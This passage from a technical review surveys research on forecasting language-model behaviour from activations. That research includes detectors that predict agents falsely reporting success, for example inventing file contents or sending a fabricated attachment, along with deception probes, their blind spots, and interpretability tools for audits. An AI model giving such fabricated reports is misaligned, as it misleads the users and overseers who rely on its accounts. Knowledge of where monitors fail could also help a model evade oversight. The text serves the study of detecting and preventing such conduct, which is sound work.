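10 / √(10² + 15²/200) = 0.99

The forecast is the same in both cases. The calculation somewhat understates how well a readout taken after the user's question can predict, because part of the 15-point spread comes from differences between questions, which the hidden state can reflect. It applies more directly to the forecasts in *Neural Transparency*, which use only the system prompt, before the user has asked anything. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses projections onto persona vectors to estimate a model's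 mean score on each of the Big Five personality traits over a collection of inputs.

The average score is the right target for choosing a system prompt or comparing two models, but a monitor that has to block or release one reply must predict that reply's score, which can be far from the average. In the experiment with the "evil" vector, the scores averaged 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. The largest standard deviation possible with that average on a scale from 0 to 100 is 48.6, which would require every answer to score either 0 or 100. Most answers must therefore have scored close to 0 or 100, and few can have scored near 62.

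## Agents: predicting a false report before it is written

An agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it writes some reasoning and an action, such as a web search or a command to open a file. The software around it carries out the action and adds the result to the text, so an agent's run, unlike a chatbot's answer, includes text the model didn't write. The user usually sees only the report at the end. If a file would not open, the agent can say so, or it can guess at the contents and report success.

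In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether an agent would give a false report before it wrote the report. Their detector reached an AUC of about 0.9. A version that can run on a live agent reached 0.8 after ten steps but was roughly at chance after one.

### Tasks that the agent cannot complete

The tasks follow a design by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* Each is an ordinary request with an obstacle that prevents the agent from completing it as asked:

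| Setting | Obstacle | Honest response | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tool | The tools for reading the attached file fail | Says that the file would not open | Answers as if it had read the file |
| Irrelevant file | The file opens but lacks the needed information | Says that the information is missing | Gives a specific answer as if the file supported it |
| Decoy file | The requested file is unreadable, but a readable one with a similar name is in the same folder | Says that it could not open the requested file | Answers from the decoy without mentioning the switch |
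| Missing download tool | The agent must download a document and then analyse it, but has no tool for downloading | Reports that the download failed | Invents the contents or takes them from elsewhere |
| Nonexistent document | The document to download does not exist | Reports that it found no such document | Invents the document, sometimes saving a fake copy |

Guo and colleagues define a false report by comparing two judgements of success:

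Φ(report, goal) > Φ(run, goal)

Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report describes a success but the record of the run shows a failure. The definition does not depend on intent, and an agent that admits it made up its figures counts as honest. Nobody told the agents to lie, but when the reading tool was broken, the share of runs that did not mention the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2.

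### Reading the steps before the decisive one

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-14B at temperature zero and had GPT-5.6 write more tasks in the same five settings. They trained the detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, with equal numbers of honest and false reports in each set.

In every run they located the decisive step, the first one that reveals how the run will end. It might be the step in which the agent creates a fake file or admits that the download failed. The detector used only earlier steps. For each layer, Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens the agent wrote in a step, and then averaged over steps:

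g = mean over steps s of (mean over tokens r in step s of h(s, r))

The window t covers every step before the decisive one, and the window t−7 leaves out the last seven of these. If the decisive step is the fifteenth, t covers steps 1 to 14 and t−7 covers steps 1 to 7. The detector therefore uses many forward passes rather than a single one.

The detector uses a small neural network, not a linear probe, to learn a measure of distance between runs. A new run's score is its distance from the honest training runs minus its distance from the false ones. A high score means the run looks more like those that ended in a false report. Training also penalised the detector for separating runs by setting.

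The AUC was 0.894 with all the earlier steps and 0.904 without the last seven. Li and colleagues also tested each detector on windows it was not trained on. These are some of the results:

| Trained on | Tested on t | Tested on t−3 | Tested on t−7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.894 | 0.860 | 0.899 |
| t−3 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.893 |
| t−7 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.904 |

The detectors transfer well, and the lowest of the 64 scores in the full table is 0.782. But the windows overlap heavily. In a run with 20 steps before the decisive one, the t−7 window covers 13 of them, so the two averages are bound to be similar.

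All eight detectors did best on t−7, the window that ends furthest from the decision. That is odd if the signal grows as the decision approaches. One likely reason is that only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one have a t−7 window, so the t−7 results probably come mostly from the download tasks, which produce the longest runs.

Another problem is that the windows count backwards from the decisive step, which nobody can locate while the agent is still working. If false reports tend to come earlier or later than admissions, the length of the window leaks information about which one the agent will write. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this kind of leak in a monitor that predicts whether programming agents will fail. The monitor scored 0.630 when they read it a quarter of the way through each run, a point that depends on the run's final length, but 0.566 when they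 read it at a fixed turn after about as much of the run. The final length alone scored 0.614.

### How the signal grows

A second test by Li and colleagues avoids this leak. They applied the same eight detectors, unchanged, to averages over the first k steps of each run. The mean AUC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten, when the individual detectors ranged from 0.744 to 0.853. (One sentence in the paper puts most detectors near chance at eleven steps, which is probably a misprint for one.)

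This is a better estimate of what a monitor could achieve, though the tenth-step figure covers only runs that had not yet reached the decisive step. The score after one step may be low partly because the detectors were trained on averages over longer stretches, and a detector trained on first steps might do better.

Li and colleagues give no text-only baseline, which matters a great deal here because a language model reading the transcript might forecast the report just as well. After ten steps, the transcript contains the error messages, the agent's repeated attempts and its plans for getting around the problem.

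They also cannot compare an honest run with a false run of the same task, because repeated runs at temperature zero are nearly identical. The detector may have learned only which requests tend to produce false reports, just as probes for mathematical success mostly learned which problems were hard.

Steering gives some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Li and colleagues took the difference between honest and false runs in each of five settings, averaged the differences and added the result to every layer in the runs that the detector flagged. The detector flagged 264 of the 500 test runs, and 216 of those 264 would have ended in a false report. Steering made 121 of the 216 honest and 7 unusable. It also turned 13 of the 48 honest runs that the detector had flagged by mistake into false reports. Across all 500 runs, the share of honest runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. Li and colleagues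 did not compare the vector with random ones, and, as in the tool-call experiments, the vector kept acting while the model wrote.

### Detecting a report that already exists

The probes in AgentDecept have an easier job. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email, shopping and payments, and added pressure such as a notice from a supposed authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. A judge model compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. It sorted misleading reports into three types:

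- Falsification: the agent states something that the record contradicts.
- Concealment: the agent leaves out a material fact that it had already observed.
- Equivocation: the agent uses evasive wording about a problem that it had already observed.

In one task the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created its own text file with the original filename, sent it and reported success. This second agent scored higher on task completion. Among the runs where the judge could reach a verdict, it found misleading reports in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5.

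Zhang and colleagues fed finished transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained one linear probe per type on its hidden states. A run's score was the highest score of any token the agent wrote. On transcripts from Gemini, the falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979, and the three probes combined had an AUC of 0.943.

These figures look better than those of Li and colleagues, but the probes were applied after the false report had been written, so in Kortukov and colleagues' terms they detect the behaviour rather than predict it. The probes also read the hidden states of a model that had only the transcript, so they can't pick up anything that Gemini represented but did not write.

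The AUC overstates the probe's practical performance, even for detection. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 falsifying runs (18.9%). Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent across turns, about 15% of runs of that length without falsification would still trigger at least one.

### Objections to deception probes

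Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they would need to test such a detector. The worrying case is strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A false statement alone does not establish this, because the model may be playing a role or a prompt may have changed what it believes. Misleading behaviour may also be a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical would help show whether it is trying to deceive, and language models need similar experiments.

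Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying deception in agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But they expect that much of the deception seen there is closer to a trained habit than to a plan. For example, Qwen3-14B may invent a file because its training rewarded answers that looked complete.

Researchers can reasonably predict false reports without making any claim about intent, because someone who relies on an invented medical record is harmed whether or not the agent meant to mislead. Li and colleagues do this, and state that their signals are predictors of behaviour. However, testing a detector this way doesn't show whether it would work on a model that is deliberately deceiving its overseers.

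Smith and colleagues also doubt that all deception must share an internal signal. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves out of another's way, without any component representing that tactic. False reports might likewise arise differently in each task, in which case a probe trained on some would miss others.

There is some evidence of a shared signal. A single steering direction worked across Li and colleagues' five settings, although they did not test whether a direction trained on four would work on the fifth. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a large set of deception examples also detected sabotage by coding agents, with AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. The best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions scored nearly as well, at 0.977 and 0.976. Smith and colleagues themselves consider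 the difficulties surmountable.

Haralambiev (2026) adds in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes for deceptive intent can miss a model that believes its own justification for harmful behaviour. Training probes on outcomes instead of intent might avoid this, but Li and colleagues did not test such a model.

### Replies that have not arrived yet

When a model answers a question by itself, its weights, the prompt and the temperature determine the behaviour probability. For an agent they do not, because part of the text comes from the environment. If x is the text so far and o is a possible reply from a tool, then

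q(x) = Σ P(o | x) · q(x, o), with the sum running over every possible reply o

The probability P(o | x) depends on the world outside the model. Suppose a file tool fails in half of all runs, and the agent falsely reports success in 80% of those runs and in none of the others. Before the agent calls the tool, the probability q of a false report is 0.4, so the best possible accuracy is 60%. After the tool replies, the best possible accuracy is 90%. No probe can beat 60% before the call unless the text hints that the tool is broken.

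Sometimes the text does contain such a hint. The maze agent's prompt included the whole map, and an agent's list of tools shows when it has no download tool. But the text doesn't show that a document doesn't exist until the agent has searched for it. Li and colleagues' tasks also make early prediction look easier than it is, because every task contains an obstacle and the detector only has to predict how the agent responds. In ordinary use most tools work, so an early forecast must also predict whether the agent will meet an obstacle.

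Zhang and colleagues varied when the outside text arrives. They took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had given a misleading report after an authority notice at the start, and reran them with the notice delayed. When it arrived at turn 2, 12 of 23 runs were misleading. Some of this drop is expected, because they had chosen tasks on which the model had already misled the user once.

Search agents show the same limit over longer runs. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer hard research questions and state their confidence at every step. At the end, stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with a mean AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. The agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run on one benchmark, so early confidence often concerned a search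 they later dropped. Hidden states might contain more information than these output signals.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes could predict failure from the first round in two simple environments, a crafting game and a simulated shop. Scores based on visible behaviour barely beat chance at that point. Using the probes to stop runs saved up to 60.2% of the generated tokens, with a target of sparing 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. However, over a third of all runs finished within two rounds, so for many runs the first round is not very early.

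The scores also pool different tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same programming task, hidden-state probes on two models averaged AUCs of only 0.509 and 0.513 in the first ten turns. The hidden states contained very little information about how an attempt would end, although the code repository could be identified from them with an AUC of up to 1.00.

### Similar states and similar runs

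Another approach compares several runs of one task with each other. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 trivia questions with a search tool, ten times each at temperature 0.5. They took the hidden state at the end of the fourth step and averaged its cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

similarity = mean of cos(h(i), h(j)) over every pair of runs i and j

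Questions whose ten runs had similar states at step 4 tended to have runs of similar length. The correlation between this similarity and the variation in the number of steps (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences between questions in how much run length varied. The correlation was −0.65 in a Qwen model and −0.36 in Phi-3. On a second set of questions it was −0.83, but that was measured at step 3 of runs that averaged about five steps.

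The correlation is with consistency, not correctness. Mean similarity was 0.903 on questions the model usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the difference was not significant. Similar states also did not predict that runs would agree on an answer. The correlation was −0.57 on the easier half of the questions but only −0.02 on the harder half.

Much of the correlation comes from the environment. Overlap in the texts the runs retrieved in their first three steps predicted consistency better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the hidden states added nothing significant. Agents that have read the same pages have similar hidden states and go on to behave similarly.

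The paper's title refers to premature commitment, in which an agent settles on a course before seeing evidence that should change it. The experiment can't identify this, because Mehta and Datta never observed a run rejecting such evidence. The measure also doesn't give a forecast from one run. A monitor that used three partial runs of each question distinguished consistent questions from variable ones with an AUC of 0.81, apparently on an easier version of the task that leaves out the middle 60% of questions.

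Mehta and Datta also inserted text into the prompt at step 3. A neutral filler raised the similarity of the states at step 4 from 0.922 to 0.979, but the variation in run length also rose, from 0.112 to 0.132, so more similar states did not make the runs more consistent. An instruction to commit to one strategy raised similarity to 0.995 and reduced the variation to 0.095, but did not make the answers more accurate. The variation was significantly lower than with the filler, but after they corrected for multiple comparisons, it was not significantly lower than with no added text.

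## Do tools that read activations help forecast behaviour?

Li and colleagues needed runs already sorted into honest and false reports to build their detector. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model usually has no such labels, because they don't yet know which behaviour to look for. General interpretability tools can describe a model's activations without a target behaviour, but in tests from 2026, most of them did not improve forecasts of what a model would do. Models trained to make one specific forecast often did well.

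One large test covers three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words.
- A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a short passage of ordinary text, from which a second network must be able to rebuild the activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features from a long list, each with a short description.

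### Finding behaviours and their causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from the idea that a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict when the behaviour will disappear. To collect test cases, these researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme built an automated pipeline called CHIVE. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
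2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question that tests for it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit it samples 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30. Showing the function without the surrounding program made no difference, so the mistake came from the parameter names.

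Each experiment then becomes a claim that a certain edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The difference between two shares, each measured from 30 answers, has a standard error of at most 13 points, so a 50-point change is very unlikely to be noise. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each was a hypothesis the agent had thought worth testing.

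### Tools against the transcript

A predictor model receives the conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors could also query one of the three tools up to five times. They could not run the edited prompt, since that would amount to doing the experiment. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the AUCs were:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
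|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning, for different numbers of tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools were also no more useful on all 4,433 claims before quality filtering, which removed behaviours with vague causes and so may have favoured predictors that read the text.

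Each tool reversed the predictor's verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, but the helpful and harmful reversals roughly cancelled out. The natural-language autoencoder mostly shifted verdicts towards "no effect", which lowered accuracy on the true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on the false ones from 74% to 81%.

In one of the harmful cases, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default value for a different tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xQc is one. Given these descriptions, the predictor wrongly judged that changing the default would have no effect, although without them it had noticed that the name appeared only as that default.

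Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that the tools' outputs usually mention both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs described such a link for three of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Weaker hints were common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the transcript.

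### How far this applies to real audits

The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an auditor to find it. Such narrow training tends to leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word that the conversation never mentions. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters.

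In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why real audits may differ from CHIVE. First, most behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as a coding mistake. An audit may study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer internal representation. Second, auditors often want to know what the model believed, for example whether it thought bypassing a permission was legitimate, rather than what would have changed its behaviour.

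They partly answer the second point. The claim that a model thought a bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if it implies that the model would otherwise have held back, which is a prediction about a different situation. They also acknowledge that most case studies in Anthropic's own system cards (the reports published with new models) don't compare the tools with simply reading the transcript, so it's unclear how much the tools contributed.

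Another defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour, including one where the model planned its rhymes. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are few, and a tool could still be useful for flagging odd transcripts among thousands, but once someone has noticed a behaviour, a language model can often guess its cause without the tool.

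### Reading one pass of silent reasoning

Natural-language autoencoders might do better where there is no written reasoning to read. In June 2026, researchers tested this on about 900 competition mathematics problems, which the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. The activation verbalizer, the half of the autoencoder that puts activations into words, then described the activation at the last position before the answer.

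Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.3 70B each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. When Gemma was right, its answer appeared somewhere in the description 84% of the time, but stood out from the other numbers only 42% of the time. When Gemma was wrong, its answer appeared 47% of the time and never stood out. The description resembled a coherent line of working for 16% of the correct answers and one of the 78 wrong ones. The pattern was similar for Llama.

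The verbalizer may even have made up the working it described. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem text alone, the best of ten was as good for rebuilding the activation as the real description. The autoencoders were also imprecise. When the researchers varied the price in a problem about soup cans, the average activation over all the versions was closer to each version's true activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was. However, the description came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, where the model may not yet have reached an answer.

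### Pando: gradients help, a little

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tested a wider range of tools on models whose decision rules they knew exactly. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to answer yes or no about an input with ten fields. In one scenario, the input was a car, and the model decided whether to buy it. Each copy learned its own hidden rule based on one to four of the fields. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a confident but false explanation based on other fields, and some learned no explanation.

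A language model saw ten inputs with the copy's answers, plus the output of one tool on those ten inputs, and wrote down its best guess at the rule. A second language model applied the guess to 90 new inputs. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
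| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model works best when it explains itself truthfully. When it doesn't, only the gradient method and relevance patching, a refinement of it, reliably help. The gradient score for a field is

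score(field) = Σ |∂m/∂e(t)|, with the sum running over every token t in the field

where m is the logit margin between yes and no, and e(t) is the vector for token t. It measures how much the margin would move if the field changed slightly, so it approximates an edit to the prompt. Zhong and colleagues checked what determined each tool's scores. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained a further 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, after they accounted for which field it was and its value. For the logit lens, this figure was 2.3%, and 46.8% of the variation depended simply on which field it was. Like the tools in CHIVE, it mostly reflected what the text was about.

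The gain from gradients is modest. A simple program with no access to the models searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, about the same as the gradient method. The program was given the general form of the rules, which a real auditor would not have, but its score suggests that better reasoning about the same examples could replace much of what the gradients add.

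Gradients are also harder to apply to ordinary behaviour. In Pando, the behaviour is a single yes or no, so there is one margin between the two answers to differentiate. A story that turns unexpectedly dark over 400 tokens has no such margin, and gradients can't pass through the sampling of each token. CHIVE did not include gradient methods, so nobody has shown whether they would help there.

### Training a model to make the forecast

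Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and a claim, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 examples from investigations that cost about $26,000 in calls to Claude. On new claims, Qwen3-8B and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model both came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

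The training also transferred to planted hints, which it had not covered. In one test, a user described a quarrel and added an opinion about who was at fault, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. Afterwards, it did so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model predicted a change in 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, and never otherwise. It ranked the cases much more accurately than it answered, so its yes-or-no threshold was misplaced, as in the logic experiments of Villuri and colleagues.

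A model trained to forecast itself might be using its own internal state, or it might just have learned how such a model tends to behave. To tell which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B. Llama forecast Qwen as well as Qwen forecast itself, and the same was true when they swapped the roles. They also trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text. These explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

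Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) made a similar attempt with reasoning models in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. Their Behavior Forecaster reads one complete run (the prompt, the reasoning and the answer) in a single forward pass and predicts what would happen in other runs. It has two versions:

- Rerun consistency is the chance that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer. The label is the share of the other nine or so runs that agree.
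- Counterfactual sensitivity is how much less often the model gives the same answer after the removal of one part of the prompt. Each label needs ten new runs.

Rerun consistency is the probability of a behaviour, namely giving a particular answer. Levy and colleagues started the forecaster as a copy of the model it forecasts and trained all of its weights. For sensitivity, they repeated the prompt after the answer so that readings at the prompt's tokens could take the reasoning into account.

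On Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.653 with measured sensitivity and 0.740 with measured consistency. Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same runs, reached 0.522 for sensitivity and 0.267 for consistency, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.417 and 0.224. The probability of the final answer, a common single-pass measure of confidence, had a correlation of only 0.206 with consistency.

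Versions of the forecaster for a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, indicate where the signal comes from:

| Version | Sensitivity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecaster | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| Without the reasoning text | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Random starting weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| OLMo's weights frozen, only the final predictor trained | 0.245 | 0.475 |

Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning substantially hurts both tasks. Their figures support this for consistency, but the sensitivity score falls by only 0.009, so the prompt and answer seem to be enough to forecast sensitivity. The frozen version is closest to an ordinary probe, since it can use only what OLMo's hidden states already make available. It did no better on consistency than a network that started from random weights, and far worse on sensitivity.

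The forecaster outperforms the two readers partly because it was trained on labelled examples and they were not. Its lead also depends on familiar data. When Levy and colleagues trained the consistency version on two datasets and tested it on a third without further training, the correlation was between 0.005 and 0.242. After at most about 600 training steps on the third dataset, it rose to between 0.193 and 0.539. Opus nearly matched the forecaster at predicting whether a model had relied on a hint (0.768 against 0.800), and it beat a forecaster trained only on that task (0.732).

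### Which steps of the reasoning matter

Researchers have also used trained probes to estimate how much each step of a chain of thought contributes to the answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures this by resampling, which takes hundreds of rollouts per prompt. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (ICML 2026) reports that lightweight probes on hidden states can identify the important sentences with a small fraction of the compute. It interprets this as evidence that importance is a real property of the model's computation rather than an artefact of the measurement, though a probe's success alone doesn't establish that.

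In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) instead define a step as important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. They took five models' correct solutions to mathematics problems and deleted steps one by one, keeping a deletion only if at least four of five completions were still correct and the shortened text remained plausible to the model. Typically, a fifth to a third of the steps were left.

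A small neural network then predicted whether a step was important from the model's hidden states at that step, before the model had written any later steps. It was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same text but not trained on the labels, was right at most 60% of the time. Smaller text models trained on the labels had accuracies in between.

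Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the text alone is probably not enough to predict a step's importance. However, hidden states from a different model, which had only read the finished text, predicted importance just as well, which weakens their conclusion. A capable model can therefore get this information from the text, provided someone trains a classifier on its hidden states. The task was also somewhat easier because they left out steps of intermediate importance.

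Text does seem to be an incomplete guide to which reasoning steps matter when their effect on the final answer is measured by resampling. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, two sentences in one solution both begin by mentioning a possible error. One left the probability of the final answer unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models trained to identify influential steps from the text did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but poorly on correct ones. Comparing these models with activation probes on the same resampled labels would show whether hidden states contain information that the text models miss.

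### Why a trained probe can succeed where a general tool doesn't

One difference is that researchers train a probe on labels for the outcome they want to predict, whereas they train an autoencoder to rebuild the whole activation. Suppose 1% of an activation's squared length determines whether the model will refuse, and the other 99% encodes the topic, the style and the next word. An autoencoder that recovers 90% of the squared length could lose all of that 1%, while a probe trained on refusals would rely almost entirely on it.

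Training labels also affect what a probe detects in the same activations. Subhnil and colleagues trained one probe on whether final answers were correct and another largely on success rates from resampling. They then paired solutions ruined by a single step with wrong solutions that could still have succeeded. The first probe scored the ruined solution higher in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in 40%. The probes also differed in design, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal.

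Baselines matter just as much. An AUC of 0.81 would have looked like a success if Karvonen and colleagues had compared their tools only with guessing. Many trained probes, including those of Kortukov and colleagues, have never been compared with a text-based baseline as strong as the one Karvonen and colleagues used.

CHIVE also asks a different question. A behaviour probe estimates the behaviour probability q(x). A claim in CHIVE concerns

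Δ = q(x′) − q(x)

where x′ is the edited prompt. Each claim already includes the measured value of q(x), such as 87% for the randomNum mistake, so even a perfect probe on the original prompt would tell the predictor nothing new. Running the probe on x′ might help a good deal, at the cost of one forward pass, but the rules excluded it as too close to running the experiment.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest training the existing tools on their data, which would provide the labels the tools lack. However, the activations themselves may add only a little, since Llama learned to forecast Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did without access to Qwen's hidden states.
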